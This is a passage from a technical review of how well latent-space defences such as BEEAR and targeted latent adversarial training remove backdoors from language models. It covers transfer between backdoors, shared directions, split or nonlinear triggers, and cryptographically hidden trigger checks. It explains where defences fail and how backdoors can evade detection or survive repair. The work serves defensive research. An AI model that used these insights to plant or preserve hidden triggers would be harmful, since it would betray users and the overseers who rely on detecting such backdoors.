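The article's main text describes the pooled figures as means and gives a slightly lower figure, 0.93, for Llama-3.1-8B. The true averages for the two smallest Llama and Qwen models are much lower, mainly because each model had barely learned one letter-case backdoor. The Gaperon averages leave out the Bob backdoor because its success rate never changed when any other backdoor was removed, which leaves its correlation undefined.

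Even the high correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because they include every step of every training run. At the first steps, each removal has hardly changed the model, so the distance is large and the backdoor still works. If the distance and the backdoor's effectiveness then both fall as training proceeds, they will be correlated within that run whatever the reason. The correlations also depend on the distance measure. The researchers report the same qualitative pattern with Euclidean distance as with cosine distance, but for Qwen3-8B the pooled correlation drops from 0.90 to 0.73 and the average per backdoor from 0.89 to 0.43.

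A small distance may also be a consequence of the transfer as much as its cause. If removing German stops the French trigger from working, then the model must now behave on texts with the French trigger much as it does after French's own removal, so its components have probably changed in a similar way.

The distance also ignores direction. Two removals could each change a component by 0.6 but push its output in opposite directions, and they would be identical under CASD. The distance is therefore not evidence that the French and German triggers shift the hidden states along a common vector, which a universal perturbation would need. A defender can't use it to predict which unknown backdoors a repair will affect, because computing it requires the trigger and a model with that backdoor already removed.

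### From a known trigger to a perturbation

All of these repairs used a real trigger in real text, which BEEAR and targeted LAT don't need. The experiment shows that a repair for one target sometimes carries over to another, but not whether a repair found by searching the hidden states would do the same. The models were also trained only to continue text, not to refuse harmful requests, so the usual BEEAR setup would need changes to apply to them.

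In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) came closer to the perturbation question by altering hidden states directly. They worked mainly with versions of Qwen3-8B that each carried one backdoor. The target behaviours included complying with harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, writing a fixed threatening sentence, giving dangerous advice when the prompt names a certain country, and misjudging the sentiment of a text. They planted the sentiment backdoor in two ways, by fine-tuning and by editing the weights.

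They took the average difference between hidden states with and without the trigger in one backdoored model, and subtracted it from the hidden states of triggered prompts in the others. They used the same direction for all prompts, much like a universal perturbation. They also used a sparse autoencoder to find five features that changed strongly in at least two of three source backdoors, and tried subtracting each one. The table gives the reduction in attack success for the average direction and for the two features that worked best on the backdoors they had not used to select features.

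| Target behaviour | Average direction | Feature 25828 | Feature 33881 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance (source) | 79.8% | 89% | 98% |
| Fixed sentence (source) | 62.0% | 97% | 8% |
| Refusing harmless requests | 77.0% | 100% | 44% |
| Dangerous advice by country | 39.4% | 81% | 79% |
| Sentiment, fine-tuned | 0.0% | 0% | 96% |
| Sentiment, edited | 1.9% | 5% | 42% |

Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that many backdoors pass through a shared bottleneck, but that it is "not universal". The evidence supports both claims. An intervention learned from one backdoor can stop a quite different one, even though the researchers trained them separately and with different triggers. But no single intervention works on every backdoor. The average direction, which is closest to what BEEAR looks for, had practically no effect on the sentiment backdoors. The second feature stopped the fine-tuned sentiment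 backdoor but barely affected the fixed-sentence one.

Two of the three directions suppressed the fixed sentence well here, which seems to contradict the study of eight backdoors. However, subtracting a large vector while the model runs is cruder than retraining, and can stop a behaviour by disturbing whatever it depends on. The fixed sentence was also one of the three source backdoors the researchers chose their features from.

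Adding the average direction to prompts without a trigger made the fine-tuned sentiment model show its target behaviour 61% of the time, but subtracting the same direction from triggered prompts had no effect. This is a concern for defences that rely on a perturbation search, because the search could find a different mechanism from the one the trigger uses. Training would then block that mechanism and leave the trigger's intact. The 61% may be inflated, though, because the task has only two labels, and any disturbance that makes the model favour one of them could score well.

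### Two targets and one perturbation

The following calculation uses invented numbers to show how much depends on the angle between two trigger shifts. Suppose a model has one backdoor for harmful compliance and another for insecure code, and their trigger shifts are unit vectors $u_1$ and $u_2$ with cosine similarity $c$. Suppose also that the model writes insecure code once the component of its hidden-state change along $u_2$ reaches 0.8.

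A defender who is looking for harmful compliance finds a perturbation along the first shift, $\delta = a\,u_1$, where $a$ is its length. Its component along the second shift is

$$\delta \cdot u_2 = a\,c,$$

so it produces insecure code only if $a \ge 0.8/c$. With $c = 0.7$, the perturbation needs a length of 1.14, slightly more than the trigger's own shift. With $c = 0.1$, it needs a length of 8.

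If targeted LAT limits perturbations to a length of 1.5, a search along $u_1$ could reach the second behaviour in the first case but not in the second, where the perturbation's component along $u_2$ would be at most 0.15. A perturbation of length 0.8 along $u_2$ would be well within the limit, so the second shift meets the coverage condition, but the search misses it because it targets a different behaviour. BEEAR has no limit and could in principle reach a length of 8, but a vector eight times as long as a real trigger's shift would probably disrupt the model in many other ways before then.

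Hidden states in a real model have no single sharp threshold, and later layers may combine the two directions. The calculation also assumes that reaching the second behaviour is enough to remove it, which overstates the defender's chances.

### Why a search for harmful compliance can miss other targets

The insecure-code backdoor acts on programming tasks. When a defender runs BEEAR with its usual data, the search's score depends only on whether the model answers "Sure" to harmful requests or refuses them. Making insecure code more or less likely does not change this score, so the score does not guide the search towards insecure code.

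Even if the perturbation contained the second trigger's shift, the training step would only teach the model to refuse harmful requests when that shift is present, not to write secure code. The second backdoor could disappear only if the repair spread from one behaviour to the other, as it did from German to French but mostly not to Bob and Alice.

The defender would get no warning of this, because the attack success rate for harmful compliance would fall, usefulness scores would settle, and further searches for harmful compliance would find less and less. Even a thorough search for one target behaviour gives no information about the others. Zeng and colleagues concede this limit, and it is the reason their insecure-code test needed examples of insecure code.

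No one appears to have published a test of BEEAR or targeted LAT on one model with several unrelated target behaviours. The closest experiment is by Casper and colleagues on Llama-2-7b-chat, in which eight keywords each led to a nonsense string. Their LAT was untargeted, so the defender didn't have to specify the strings. The results, described earlier, were mixed. The researchers measured how far the probability the model assigned to the strings fell, which doesn't show whether it would still have produced them when given the keywords.

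LAT worked more consistently on an image classifier with eight backdoors, each linked to a randomly chosen wrong label. It balanced accuracy and backdoor removal better than adversarial training at the input did. The improvement was large for triggers that were patches stuck onto the image and very small for triggers that were natural features.

Several backdoor targets are much easier to handle in a classifier, because every possible target is on a known list. An ImageNet model has 1,000 labels, so pushing it away from the right one pushes it towards at least one of the other 999. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023) uses this to extend a theoretical result to several triggers and target labels. The quantity its method reduces is still an upper bound on the backdoor risk, and a tighter one than ordinary adversarial training provides. The result still requires the attacker's triggers to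 lie among the perturbations the defender considers, but the defender doesn't have to guess the targets.

A language model has no such list. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{45}$ possible ten-token sequences, and an attacker could choose any of them as a target. The defender turned to hidden states because there were too many possible triggers to search, but there are too many possible outputs to search as well.

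### Listing more behaviours or searching again

The obvious reply is that the defender can name more than one unwanted behaviour. This is a good reply as far as it goes. In the illustration, suppose the defender looks for a single vector whose component along both shifts is at least 0.8. The shortest one lies halfway between them and has length

$$\frac{0.8}{\sqrt{(1+c)/2}}.$$

With $c = 0.1$ this length is 1.08, compared with 8 for a perturbation along the first shift alone. The second target is easy to reach once the defender includes it in the search. The defender could also search for each behaviour separately, which would need a length of only 0.8 each time and would avoid the need for one vector that produces both.

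If one run of BEEAR takes under ten minutes, a defender could run it for twenty behaviours in less than four hours, so computing time is not a major obstacle. Preparing the data takes more work, because each behaviour needs its own prompts, good answers and bad answers. Nobody seems to have checked whether a later run can weaken the effect of an earlier one. The defender could guard against that by including all the behaviours in every round.

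The list might be short if backdoors fall into groups, as the languages and letter cases did in Llama-3.1-8B, because one example from each group might be enough. A defender who listed German could also cover French without having thought of it. The results for the fixed sentences suggest that this can't be counted on, since the Bob sentence was not a reliable substitute for the Alice sentence even though they differ by only one name.

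Repeating the search from a new starting point without changing the list helps less. It may reveal another way to make the model comply with harmful requests, which is useful if several triggers cause that behaviour, but it doesn't make the search any more likely to look for a fixed sentence.

The defender could instead drop the list of targets and use an untargeted search. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the result as generic robustness that doesn't draw on the defender's knowledge of particular failures. The defender has no such knowledge of an unlisted target, so little is lost. But an untargeted search may only find perturbations that make the model produce gibberish, and the model can learn to resist these while keeping a backdoor that produces fluent French or working code with a security flaw. The mixed results on the eight nonsense strings give no reason to expect better.

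A researcher could test this by running targeted LAT on the Llama-3.1-8B model with eight backdoors, listing French as the only target, counting how many of the eight triggers still work, and then adding one behaviour at a time to the list. If German and the letter-case backdoors disappeared along with French, a short list of varied behaviours might protect against many that the defender had not thought of. If only French disappeared, the defender would have to name every target in advance.

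## Triggers spread over text and layers or combined nonlinearly

Researchers call a backdoor "distributed" for three reasons. The trigger may have several parts in different places in the text, all of which must be present. The computation that leads from the trigger to the target behaviour may run through many layers. Or the trigger may be a nonlinear condition, so the model's response to several features together isn't the sum of its responses to each one.

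A trigger can be spread over text, spread over layers or combined nonlinearly without having the other two properties. For example, a model may process a one-word trigger in twenty layers. A writing style is spread over every sentence, but a model might detect it linearly, by adding up many small cues. The parts of a split trigger may also merge into one signal after a few layers, which may be why Iwahana and colleagues could remove a two-part trigger with a dummy backdoor.

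Ordinary text rarely contains every part of a split trigger by accident, and a filter that looks for one odd phrase may miss the parts. Neither advantage helps an attacker against BEEAR or LAT, because these methods don't search for trigger text. Against them, the effect of splitting depends on how the parts change the hidden states and how the model combines those changes.

### Two features and an "and" rule

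The next two examples use invented numbers. Suppose only two directions matter at the layer the defender perturbs. A clean prompt has the state (0, 0). Part A of the trigger adds 1 to the first coordinate, and part B adds 1 to the second. The table shows when the backdoor fires under two rules.

| Parts present | State | "And" rule: sum above 1.5 | "Exactly one" rule: difference above 0.5 either way |
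|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | no | no |
| A only | (1, 0) | no | yes |
| B only | (0, 1) | no | yes |
| Both | (1, 1) | yes | no |

Under the "and" rule, someone who tests prompts has to guess both parts of the trigger at once, because neither does anything alone. A defender who perturbs the hidden state has an easier task, because adding (1, 1) to the clean state fires the backdoor with no trigger in the prompt. If the rule is a smooth version of this threshold, as it would be in a trained network, splitting the trigger doesn't stop a gradient search, because raising either coordinate brings the sum closer to 1.5.

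A length bound can stop it, however. The nearest state at the threshold is (0.75, 0.75), at a distance of

$$\frac{1.5}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 1.06.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is below 1.06, no permitted perturbation fires the backdoor, and training has nothing to correct.

A slightly larger bound can make a backdoor seem removed when it still works. With $\varepsilon = 1.2$, the search fires the backdoor, but the trigger's own shift, (1, 1), is outside the permitted set because its length is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. A perturbation of length 1.2 can reach a sum of at most $1.2\sqrt{2} \approx 1.70$, so training might raise the model's threshold from 1.5 to just over 1.70. The search would then fail, but the real trigger, with a sum of 2, would still work.

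The same table could also come from a rule that multiplies the two coordinates and fires when $h_1 h_2 > 0.5$. The gradient of the product is $(h_2, h_1)$, which is zero at the clean state. BEEAR starts its search from a perturbation of zero, so this rule would give it no initial direction. From (0.1, 0.1), the gradient points towards (1, 1), so random starting points would help. In a real model, other parts of the loss would also move the search away from zero, although perhaps towards a general way of switching off refusal.

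### Two features and an "exactly one" rule

Length is much less of a problem under the "exactly one" rule, because the nearest states at the threshold, (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25), are only 0.35 from the clean state. But they are on opposite sides of the clean state, and a search that follows the gradient will go to only one side.

Suppose the search finds (1, 0). Training can then stop the backdoor from activating when the first coordinate exceeds the second, without changing what happens when the second exceeds the first, so (0, 1) still activates it. In BEEAR's next round, (1, 0) no longer works, so the search may find (0, 1), and training can disable that too.

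This works only if there is a next round, and BEEAR's stopping rule doesn't ensure one. Because BEEAR discards each perturbation after use, training against (0, 1) could also partly restore the response to (1, 0). A defender could reduce this risk by keeping the old perturbations and training on all of them.

Targeted LAT might handle both sides in the same step, because its search may go in different directions for different prompts. However, the method does not require the search to try both. With $\varepsilon = 1$, coverage holds because the permitted set contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the defence can still fail if the search misses one of them.

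Averaging would work poorly here, even for a defender with examples of both triggers, because the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), where the difference between the coordinates is zero and the backdoor doesn't fire. BEEAR avoids this problem because it scores a perturbation by how the model behaves under it, not by how closely it resembles an average shift.

### What one layer and a few tokens can imitate

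Both examples describe the state before the model has combined the two features. Once a later layer has applied the rule, the hidden state may contain a single signal that activates the backdoor. A perturbation along that signal would produce the target behaviour under either rule, without the defender having to satisfy the trigger's condition. A nonlinear condition therefore mainly hinders perturbations at or before the layers that evaluate it.

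A backdoor computed over many layers needn't be an obstacle either. In these models, each layer uses the previous layer's output. If a defender could set the hidden states at one layer to their triggered values, at every token position, the later layers would compute exactly what they do with the trigger, no matter how many earlier layers had contributed.

But BEEAR perturbs only the last five tokens, so later layers can't fetch from earlier tokens what the trigger would have put there. Write $s_{\text{end}}$ for the trigger shift at the perturbed tokens and $s_{\text{rest}}$ for the shift everywhere else. For small changes, a perturbation $\delta$ has the same effect on the output as the trigger if

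$$J_{\text{end}}\,\delta = J_{\text{end}}\,s_{\text{end}} + J_{\text{rest}}\,s_{\text{rest}},$$

where each $J$ is the matrix of derivatives that gives the output's response to changes at those tokens. (This treats the trigger's own tokens as if the clean prompt had placeholders for them.) The last term is what later layers would fetch from elsewhere. The perturbation can replace it if some change at the end of the prompt has the same effect. That seems plausible for many backdoors, because the fetched information has to reach the final tokens eventually to influence the answer.

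To have the same effect as the trigger, a perturbation may have to be larger than the shift the trigger causes at the perturbed layer. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request once a signal at the final token reaches 1. By the layer that the defender perturbs, the trigger has raised the signal there to 0.4, and later attention heads add another 0.8 from the trigger's own tokens. Without the trigger, a perturbation confined to the final token must supply the full 1.0. If perturbations are bounded at 0.5, the defender can reproduce the trigger's shift at that token but cannot cause compliance, so covering the shift at the final token alone is not enough.

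Some signals may have no good replacement. For example, a later attention head might compare two distant parts of the prompt, or respond to a feature only when it appears early in the text. The search could still find another way to make the model comply, but training would then block that way instead.

Training against a good imitation of a trigger's internal signal doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is removed. The model might learn to discount the signal when it is present at layer 9, while an attention head at layer 20 can still copy the same signal from the trigger's tokens. If both routes pass through the same later component, weakening that component would block both. LAT has an advantage here because it perturbs every prompt token at four depths.

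### Where do backdoors sit inside a model?

How serious these problems are depends on where real models recognise triggers and how the signal travels. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traced both in the language-switching Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters.

The researchers used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal activity from one run into another. They ran the model on prompts with a fake trigger, replaced one attention head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely this made the first token of the French or German continuation. They then looked for the heads that carry information about the language of ordinary text by comparing French or German contexts with English ones. The text came from 1,000 English passages and their translations.

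For each task, they took the ten heads with the largest effect and measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads in the two lists. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the index was 0.33 for French (five shared heads) and 0.43 for German (six). Across all sizes and both languages, it ranged from 0.18 (three shared heads) to 0.43. Chance would give less than 0.01. The triggers thus rely partly on components that the model already used to choose its output language.

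A shared head can behave differently under the trigger than in natural text. The average output of the most strongly shared head under the trigger had a cosine similarity of between 0.13 and 0.80 with its output in natural text. The causal evidence is also weaker for French. Disabling the shared heads made German continuations harder for the model to predict, but had no significant effect on French ones in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may make French a default for these models.

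Further patching showed that information about the trigger forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. In a model with 32 layers, that would be roughly layers 2 to 8, just before the range where BEEAR works best. But some of the heads that responded most strongly to both the French trigger and ordinary French were in layers 27 and 30 of the 8-billion-parameter model. The backdoor therefore spans much of the model's depth, with the trigger recognized early and the language chosen near the end. A perturbation at layer 9 comes after the recognition stage, so it has to set off the later choice of language without the trigger having been recognized.

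Attention to the trigger's own tokens may matter for other backdoors too. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that when a trigger is present, several heads focus on it and have unusually similar attention patterns. In *Backdoor Collapse*, researchers took a model with the CalatheaOrnata trigger and made one head at a time attend equally to all tokens. The attack success rate fell most when the head was in layer 5 or 11. A perturbation at layer 9 could supply what the layer 5 heads would have contributed, but the layer 11 heads would have no trigger tokens to attend to. BEEAR's success on triggers at the start of the prompt suggests that a perturbation can often make up for the missing tokens, but nobody has measured how.

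### Small circuits and what they leave out

Other work finds that a defender who knows the trigger can disable a backdoor by switching off very little of the model. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave each neuron an on/off switch and used gradients to choose which to turn off. They counted the outputs of both attention and feed-forward layers as neurons. The optimisation rewarded normal behaviour on triggered and clean prompts, and penalised switching off more neurons than necessary.

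Switching off 0.42% of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B cut a refusal backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0% on one dataset and to 0.4% on another. The model's score on a maths benchmark fell from 72.5% to 72.0%, and its general-knowledge score fell from 68.8% to 67.2%. Switching off 3.61% of the attention heads instead was less effective, with the attack still succeeding 6.6% of the time on the first dataset and 14.4% on the second.

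The backdoor uses more than 0.42% of the neurons. The researchers also looked for a set of neurons that could run the backdoor alone, and it contained about 1.7% of the neurons in Llama and 6.8% in Qwen3-8B. Switching off only 0.18% had been enough to disable the backdoor in Qwen3-8B, because breaking a mechanism at one point takes fewer parts than running it. These percentages count neurons, not layers, so even the smaller set could be spread through the model's whole depth.

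A trigger based on poetic style was harder to remove from Llama. It made the model mislabel news articles, and its success rate fell from 100% to 15% on the original dataset and 30% on another. In Qwen, the rates fell to 11% and 7%. Some of the remaining mislabeling may have been ordinary mistakes, since a news article rewritten as a poem is harder to classify.

In *SafeSeek*, Yu and colleagues conclude that backdoor circuits are separate from general abilities, whereas Lasnier and colleagues found a trigger that reuses normal circuits. Both could be right, because Yu and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, while Lasnier and colleagues studied one from pretraining. The benchmarks in *SafeSeek* also wouldn't show the loss of a closely related skill, such as ordinary refusal, and its method explicitly looked for a small set of neurons with little overlap. Lasnier and colleagues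 leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits or need their own.

If a trigger reuses the model's normal mechanisms, a defender using LAT or BEEAR can reach those mechanisms without the trigger by searching for the behaviour. But training then has to stop the trigger from activating these mechanisms without damaging them. In the French example, the model would have to resist an unwanted switch into French but still write French when a user asks for it.

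Attention may carry a backdoor's signal even if training mainly changed other parts of the model. Chen and colleagues compared a clean fine-tuned model with one whose backdoor requires its trigger parts to occur together. Their measure of backdoor-related weight change was 0.107 higher in the backdoored model's feed-forward blocks but only 0.004 higher in its attention blocks. This needn't conflict with the patching experiments on attention heads, because patching identifies the components that carry the signal, and a head can carry a new signal without any change to its own weights.

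### A trigger in an earlier turn

The parts of a conversation that trigger a backdoor can be far from the request it affects. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied a backdoor in Llama-2-7B whose trigger appears in an earlier turn. They made 100 pairs of conversations that ended with the same harmful request and differed by one earlier word. They then measured how far the last token's final-layer hidden state extended along the refusal direction, which is the average difference between the hidden states for harmful and harmless requests.

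The trigger lowered this projection in 95 of the 100 pairs, and the average fell by 3.15, from 71.04 to 67.89. Zhang and colleagues call the effect uniform, which fairly describes its direction but not its size. Their reported effect size implies that the drop had a standard deviation of about 2.7 across pairs.

The result shows that a distant trigger can leave a fairly consistent trace at the last token, which helps a defence that perturbs only the end of a prompt. But the trace was measured at the final layer, and BEEAR usually works some twenty layers earlier, where the trace might not yet have reached the last token. The comparison also doesn't show that the lower projection causes compliance. To test that, the researchers would have to restore the missing part of the projection and see whether the model refuses again.

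### Refusal has more than one dimension

A projection along one direction may also miss much of what a trigger does. Following Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), Kim and colleagues measured refusal as a four-dimensional space. The main direction is the average difference between refusals and compliant answers to harmful requests. To find the other three, they removed this average from the differences for individual pairs of answers and took the directions that best captured the remaining variation.

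In a backdoored Qwen model with four billion parameters, the backdoor's direction overlapped substantially with refusal, and most of the overlap lay outside the main direction. If a shift were spread evenly over four perpendicular directions, it would have half its length along each, so measuring along one of them would capture only a quarter of its squared length.

Protecting more dimensions of refusal preserved more of the model's refusals when Kim and colleagues removed a backdoor that made a Gemma model insult the user. With no protection for refusal, suppressing the backdoor's direction increased the share of harmful requests the model answered by 14.0 percentage points. Protecting the main refusal direction reduced the increase to 11.6 points, and protecting all four dimensions reduced it to 7.1. Editing the layers in order and measuring again after each edit reduced it to 5.8. These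 figures come from one backdoor, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

If refusal has several dimensions, a search can switch it off in several ways. A search for a universal perturbation might find one combination of dimensions while the trigger uses another, much as a search under the "exactly one" rule finds one side. Repeated rounds would help, and separate perturbations for each prompt might too. A trigger could also shift different prompts along different refusal dimensions, and then a search for a universal perturbation would have no common direction to find.

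But the same experiments suggest that the backdoors themselves are simple. Kim and colleagues removed one backdoor direction per layer, from layers 12 to 34. Averaged over six backdoors, the attack success rate fell from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen. A backdoor that needed many independent directions at each layer should have survived this better.

Two things limit what that result shows. The researchers estimated each direction from the hidden states of the answer, so it partly represents what the model was already writing, such as the insult, as well as its response to the trigger. They also knew the trigger and edited 23 layers, which is far more than a perturbation at layer 9 can do. The choice of layers still made some difference. For the insult backdoor in Gemma, the default edit left a success rate of 3%, while editing layers 1 to 22, or all 34, reduced it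 to zero but lowered the model's general performance by 3% to 4%.

### Direct tests of the defences

The claim that these designs defeat latent removal rests mostly on geometric arguments. The closest direct test is by Chen and colleagues, who ran BEEAR on Llama-3-8B as a baseline for their own method. One backdoor required several trigger parts to occur together, like the "and" rule. On a two-label sentiment task, BEEAR lowered this backdoor's success rate from 100% to 21.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 9.9%, but also reduced the model's accuracy on clean text from 95.7% to 58.1%, not much better than guessing. Their own method lowered the success rate to 4.4%, with an accuracy of 91.3%.

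BEEAR therefore removed most of this backdoor, though less than it removed in the tests by Zeng and colleagues. It is unclear whether the rest survived because of the combined trigger. Chen and colleagues tested BEEAR on classification, whereas its developers had tested it on models that generate text, and some of the wrong labels may have been ordinary errors. Chen and colleagues were also promoting a competing method, and may not have tuned BEEAR as carefully as its developers would have.

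They also tested a backdoor that responds to meaning instead of a fixed string. In emotion classification, BEEAR cut the backdoor's success rate from 98.8% to 12.8% and left the model 88.3% accurate on clean text. For backdoors in generated text, including one whose trigger is spread over several conversation turns, Chen and colleagues describe BEEAR as relatively robust, though weaker than their method. These results are much better for BEEAR than the 59% that Iwahana and colleagues found for a writing-style trigger. Spreading out a trigger or making it abstract evidently isn't enough on its own to defeat BEEAR.

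None of these tests shows whether the model combined the trigger's parts nonlinearly at the layer BEEAR perturbed. A researcher who knows the parts A and B could check by measuring

$$I_\ell = s_\ell(A, B) - s_\ell(A) - s_\ell(B),$$

the difference between the shift for both parts together and the sum of their separate shifts. If $I_\ell$ is close to zero, the parts still simply add up at layer $\ell$. Where it becomes large, the model has begun to combine them. Running BEEAR on either side of that point would show whether the combination itself causes the difficulty.

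There is no known test of targeted LAT on a nonlinear trigger, a split trigger or a backdoor built to span many layers. BEEAR also seems untested on any backdoor whose spread over layers was measured beforehand.

Detection research gives some indirect evidence on more complicated trigger conditions. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested a language model whose trigger depends on what it infers about the user's job from the context. Two detectors that learn the normal range of hidden states and flag unusual ones did little better than chance. The paper's own method, which doesn't rely on unusual hidden states, scored 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

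BEEAR and LAT don't need triggered states to look unusual, because they search for bad behaviour. A trigger whose shift stays within the normal variation between prompts could even be easier for LAT to cover, if that shift is also small in norm. But such a shift may be hard to separate from how the model processes an ordinary prompt about someone's job. Training the model to resist the shift could then change how it answers people who really have that job.

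## Backdoors whose trigger check is cryptographic

An extreme form of nonlinear trigger rule is a check that nobody can pass without a secret. A defender who has the model's weights, knows the backdoor is there and can read the check could still be unable to write a prompt that sets it off. This rules out any defence that depends on finding the trigger, but doesn't obviously rule out BEEAR or LAT, which don't need such a prompt.

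Digital signatures are the standard example of such a check. The signer generates a private key, which can sign any message, and a public key, which anyone can use to check that a signature matches its message. Someone who has only the public key can't sign a new message, even after seeing valid signatures on many others. In a backdoored model, the weights would contain the public key and the attacker would keep the private one. The private key gives a unique signature for every input (Quanta Magazine, 2023), so there is no fixed trigger string to find. Ordinary prompts would practically never contain a valid signature, so red-teamers would have no near misses to train on.

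"Can't" here means that no feasible computation will do it. A defender could in principle try every signature, but a 256-bit signature has about $10^{77}$ possible values. Cryptographers call a problem computationally hard if no algorithm with a reasonable running time (one that grows as a polynomial in the key length) solves it with more than negligible probability. They have not proved that any such problem exists, so every theorem of this kind rests on an assumption. A common one is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

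### Hidden from queries or hidden in the weights

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. Whether a backdoor meets this definition depends on how much of the model the algorithm can see. Their first theorem covers algorithms that can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. It shows that, if one-way functions exist, an attacker can plant a backdoor in any classifier without such an algorithm being able to detect it. An attacker who holds the backdoor's secret key can make a small change to any input and choose the output. Seeing examples of triggered inputs doesn't help anyone without the key make new ones, a property called non-replicability.

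Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone who inspects the weights may well notice this backdoor. But even with access to the weights, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the backdoored model and the original give different outputs.

The second theorem covers an observer who has all the weights, but it applies to far fewer models. These are random Fourier feature networks, whose single hidden layer has random, fixed incoming weights, so training sets only the output layer. The attacker runs the unmodified training algorithm on unmodified data and tampers only with the random numbers. Detecting this would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard even for quantum computers. A similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron, assumes that a statistical problem called sparse principal component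 analysis is hard. The Fourier backdoor is replicable, because anyone who compares one triggered input with its original learns the key.

Later work has extended the second theorem, but not to ordinary language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the theorem covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. That distribution defines what a clean model looks like, and nobody has such a description for trained weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), which applies the approach to modern networks, names this gap as the obstacle to a formal proof. Defences that examine the weights failed against its backdoor in experiments, but the paper does not prove that the backdoor is fully undetectable.

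*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for certain deep networks, even an observer with unlimited computing power gains only a small advantage in detecting the backdoor from the weights. The networks must have a fixed random first layer, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and whole-number inputs. Language models fail the first requirement because their input layer is trained. The backdoor is also of a different kind, since it lets the attacker find very different inputs with nearly identical outputs instead of switching the model to a target behaviour. The paper adds that someone without the key can efficiently outperform the 2022 lattice backdoor, so an undetectable backdoor doesn't necessarily give its owner any special power.

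*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) has the result closest to language models. Its backdoors are non-replicable and undetectable even to someone with the weights, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation. Such obfuscation scrambles a program so that its code doesn't reveal which of several equivalent programs it came from. For language models, the result also assumes a steganographic function, which hides information in ordinary-looking text. But the theorem compares the backdoored model only with honest models obfuscated in the same way, and an obfuscated model would stand out among today's public models. Bogdanov and colleagues also consider such constructions far from practical.

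### Finding a trigger and reaching the behaviour

These theorems concern what an observer can learn from a model and which inputs they can find. As with other nonlinear rules, a perturbation applied after the check could supply its result directly. If the check passes that result upwards as a signal, the hidden state just above it is

$$h(x) = b(x) + c(x)\,v,$$

where $b(x)$ is what the model would have computed anyway, $c(x)$ is 1 if the prompt has a valid signature and 0 if not, and $v$ is the signal. Finding a prompt with $c(x) = 1$ takes the private key, but adding $v$ to the hidden state does not.

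A search for $v$ uses only the layers above the check, so the difficulty of forging a signature doesn't slow it down. In those layers, the backdoor looks much like one with a single-word trigger. Training them to ignore $v$ would also stop them from responding to signed prompts, so a defender could remove the backdoor even though only the attacker can produce its trigger. The conditions for a guarantee still apply.

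The position of the perturbation matters more here than for an ordinary trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that if the check in the signature design ends in a ReLU or threshold unit, small changes to the check's weights don't affect its output on unsigned inputs. Such a unit also blocks gradients from reaching the layers below it, so a search that starts below the check gets no guidance on how to pass it. If the check ended at layer 15, BEEAR at layer 9 would have this problem, while targeted LAT would also perturb layers 20 and 28, above the check.

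The same flatness protects the check from fine-tuning. Goldwasser and colleagues prove more generally that any neural network can be rewritten, with one more layer and a modest increase in size, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes it. LAT also trains by gradient descent, but the theorem may not apply to it, because the theorem concerns losses computed from the network's normal outputs and LAT computes its loss after altering the hidden states. The proof also uses units that output only 0 or 1, unlike those in language models. In addition, a defender would soon notice a model that didn't change at all during fine-tuning.

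The bypass fails if the attacker has concealed the behaviour as well as the trigger, because the layers above the check then need something that only the real trigger supplies, and adding $v$ does not provide it. This seems a minor problem for compliance with harmful requests, because a capable model already knows how to answer them. It is more serious for a target such as one particular web address, which the defender probably couldn't have named anyway.

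Few papers address whether a cryptographic trigger check makes a backdoor harder to remove. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest, only as an intuition, that obfuscation might make a backdoor harder to remove without destroying the classifier. The theorem in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* establishes undetectability and non-replicability. Neither property implies that the intermediate values are useless to someone who perturbs them, though obfuscation might make them so. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, most clearly distinguishes reconstructing the check from detecting the backdoor, finding one trigger, and removing the behaviour without identifying the check. Kaneko's results concern only reconstruction.

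### A case where reaching the behaviour doesn't help

The random Fourier network shows that a defender can reach a behaviour easily and still be unable to train it away. Write $\phi(x)$ for its hidden state and $w$ for the output weights, so that the predicted label is the sign of $w \cdot \phi(x)$. The trigger turns $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ and almost exactly reverses the sign of every number in the hidden state. The trigger shift is therefore

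$$s(x) = \phi(x') - \phi(x) \approx -2\,\phi(x).$$

The shift depends entirely on the input, so two inputs with orthogonal hidden states also have orthogonal shifts. The new score is $w \cdot \phi(x') \approx -\,w \cdot \phi(x)$, so the label flips whatever $w$ is.

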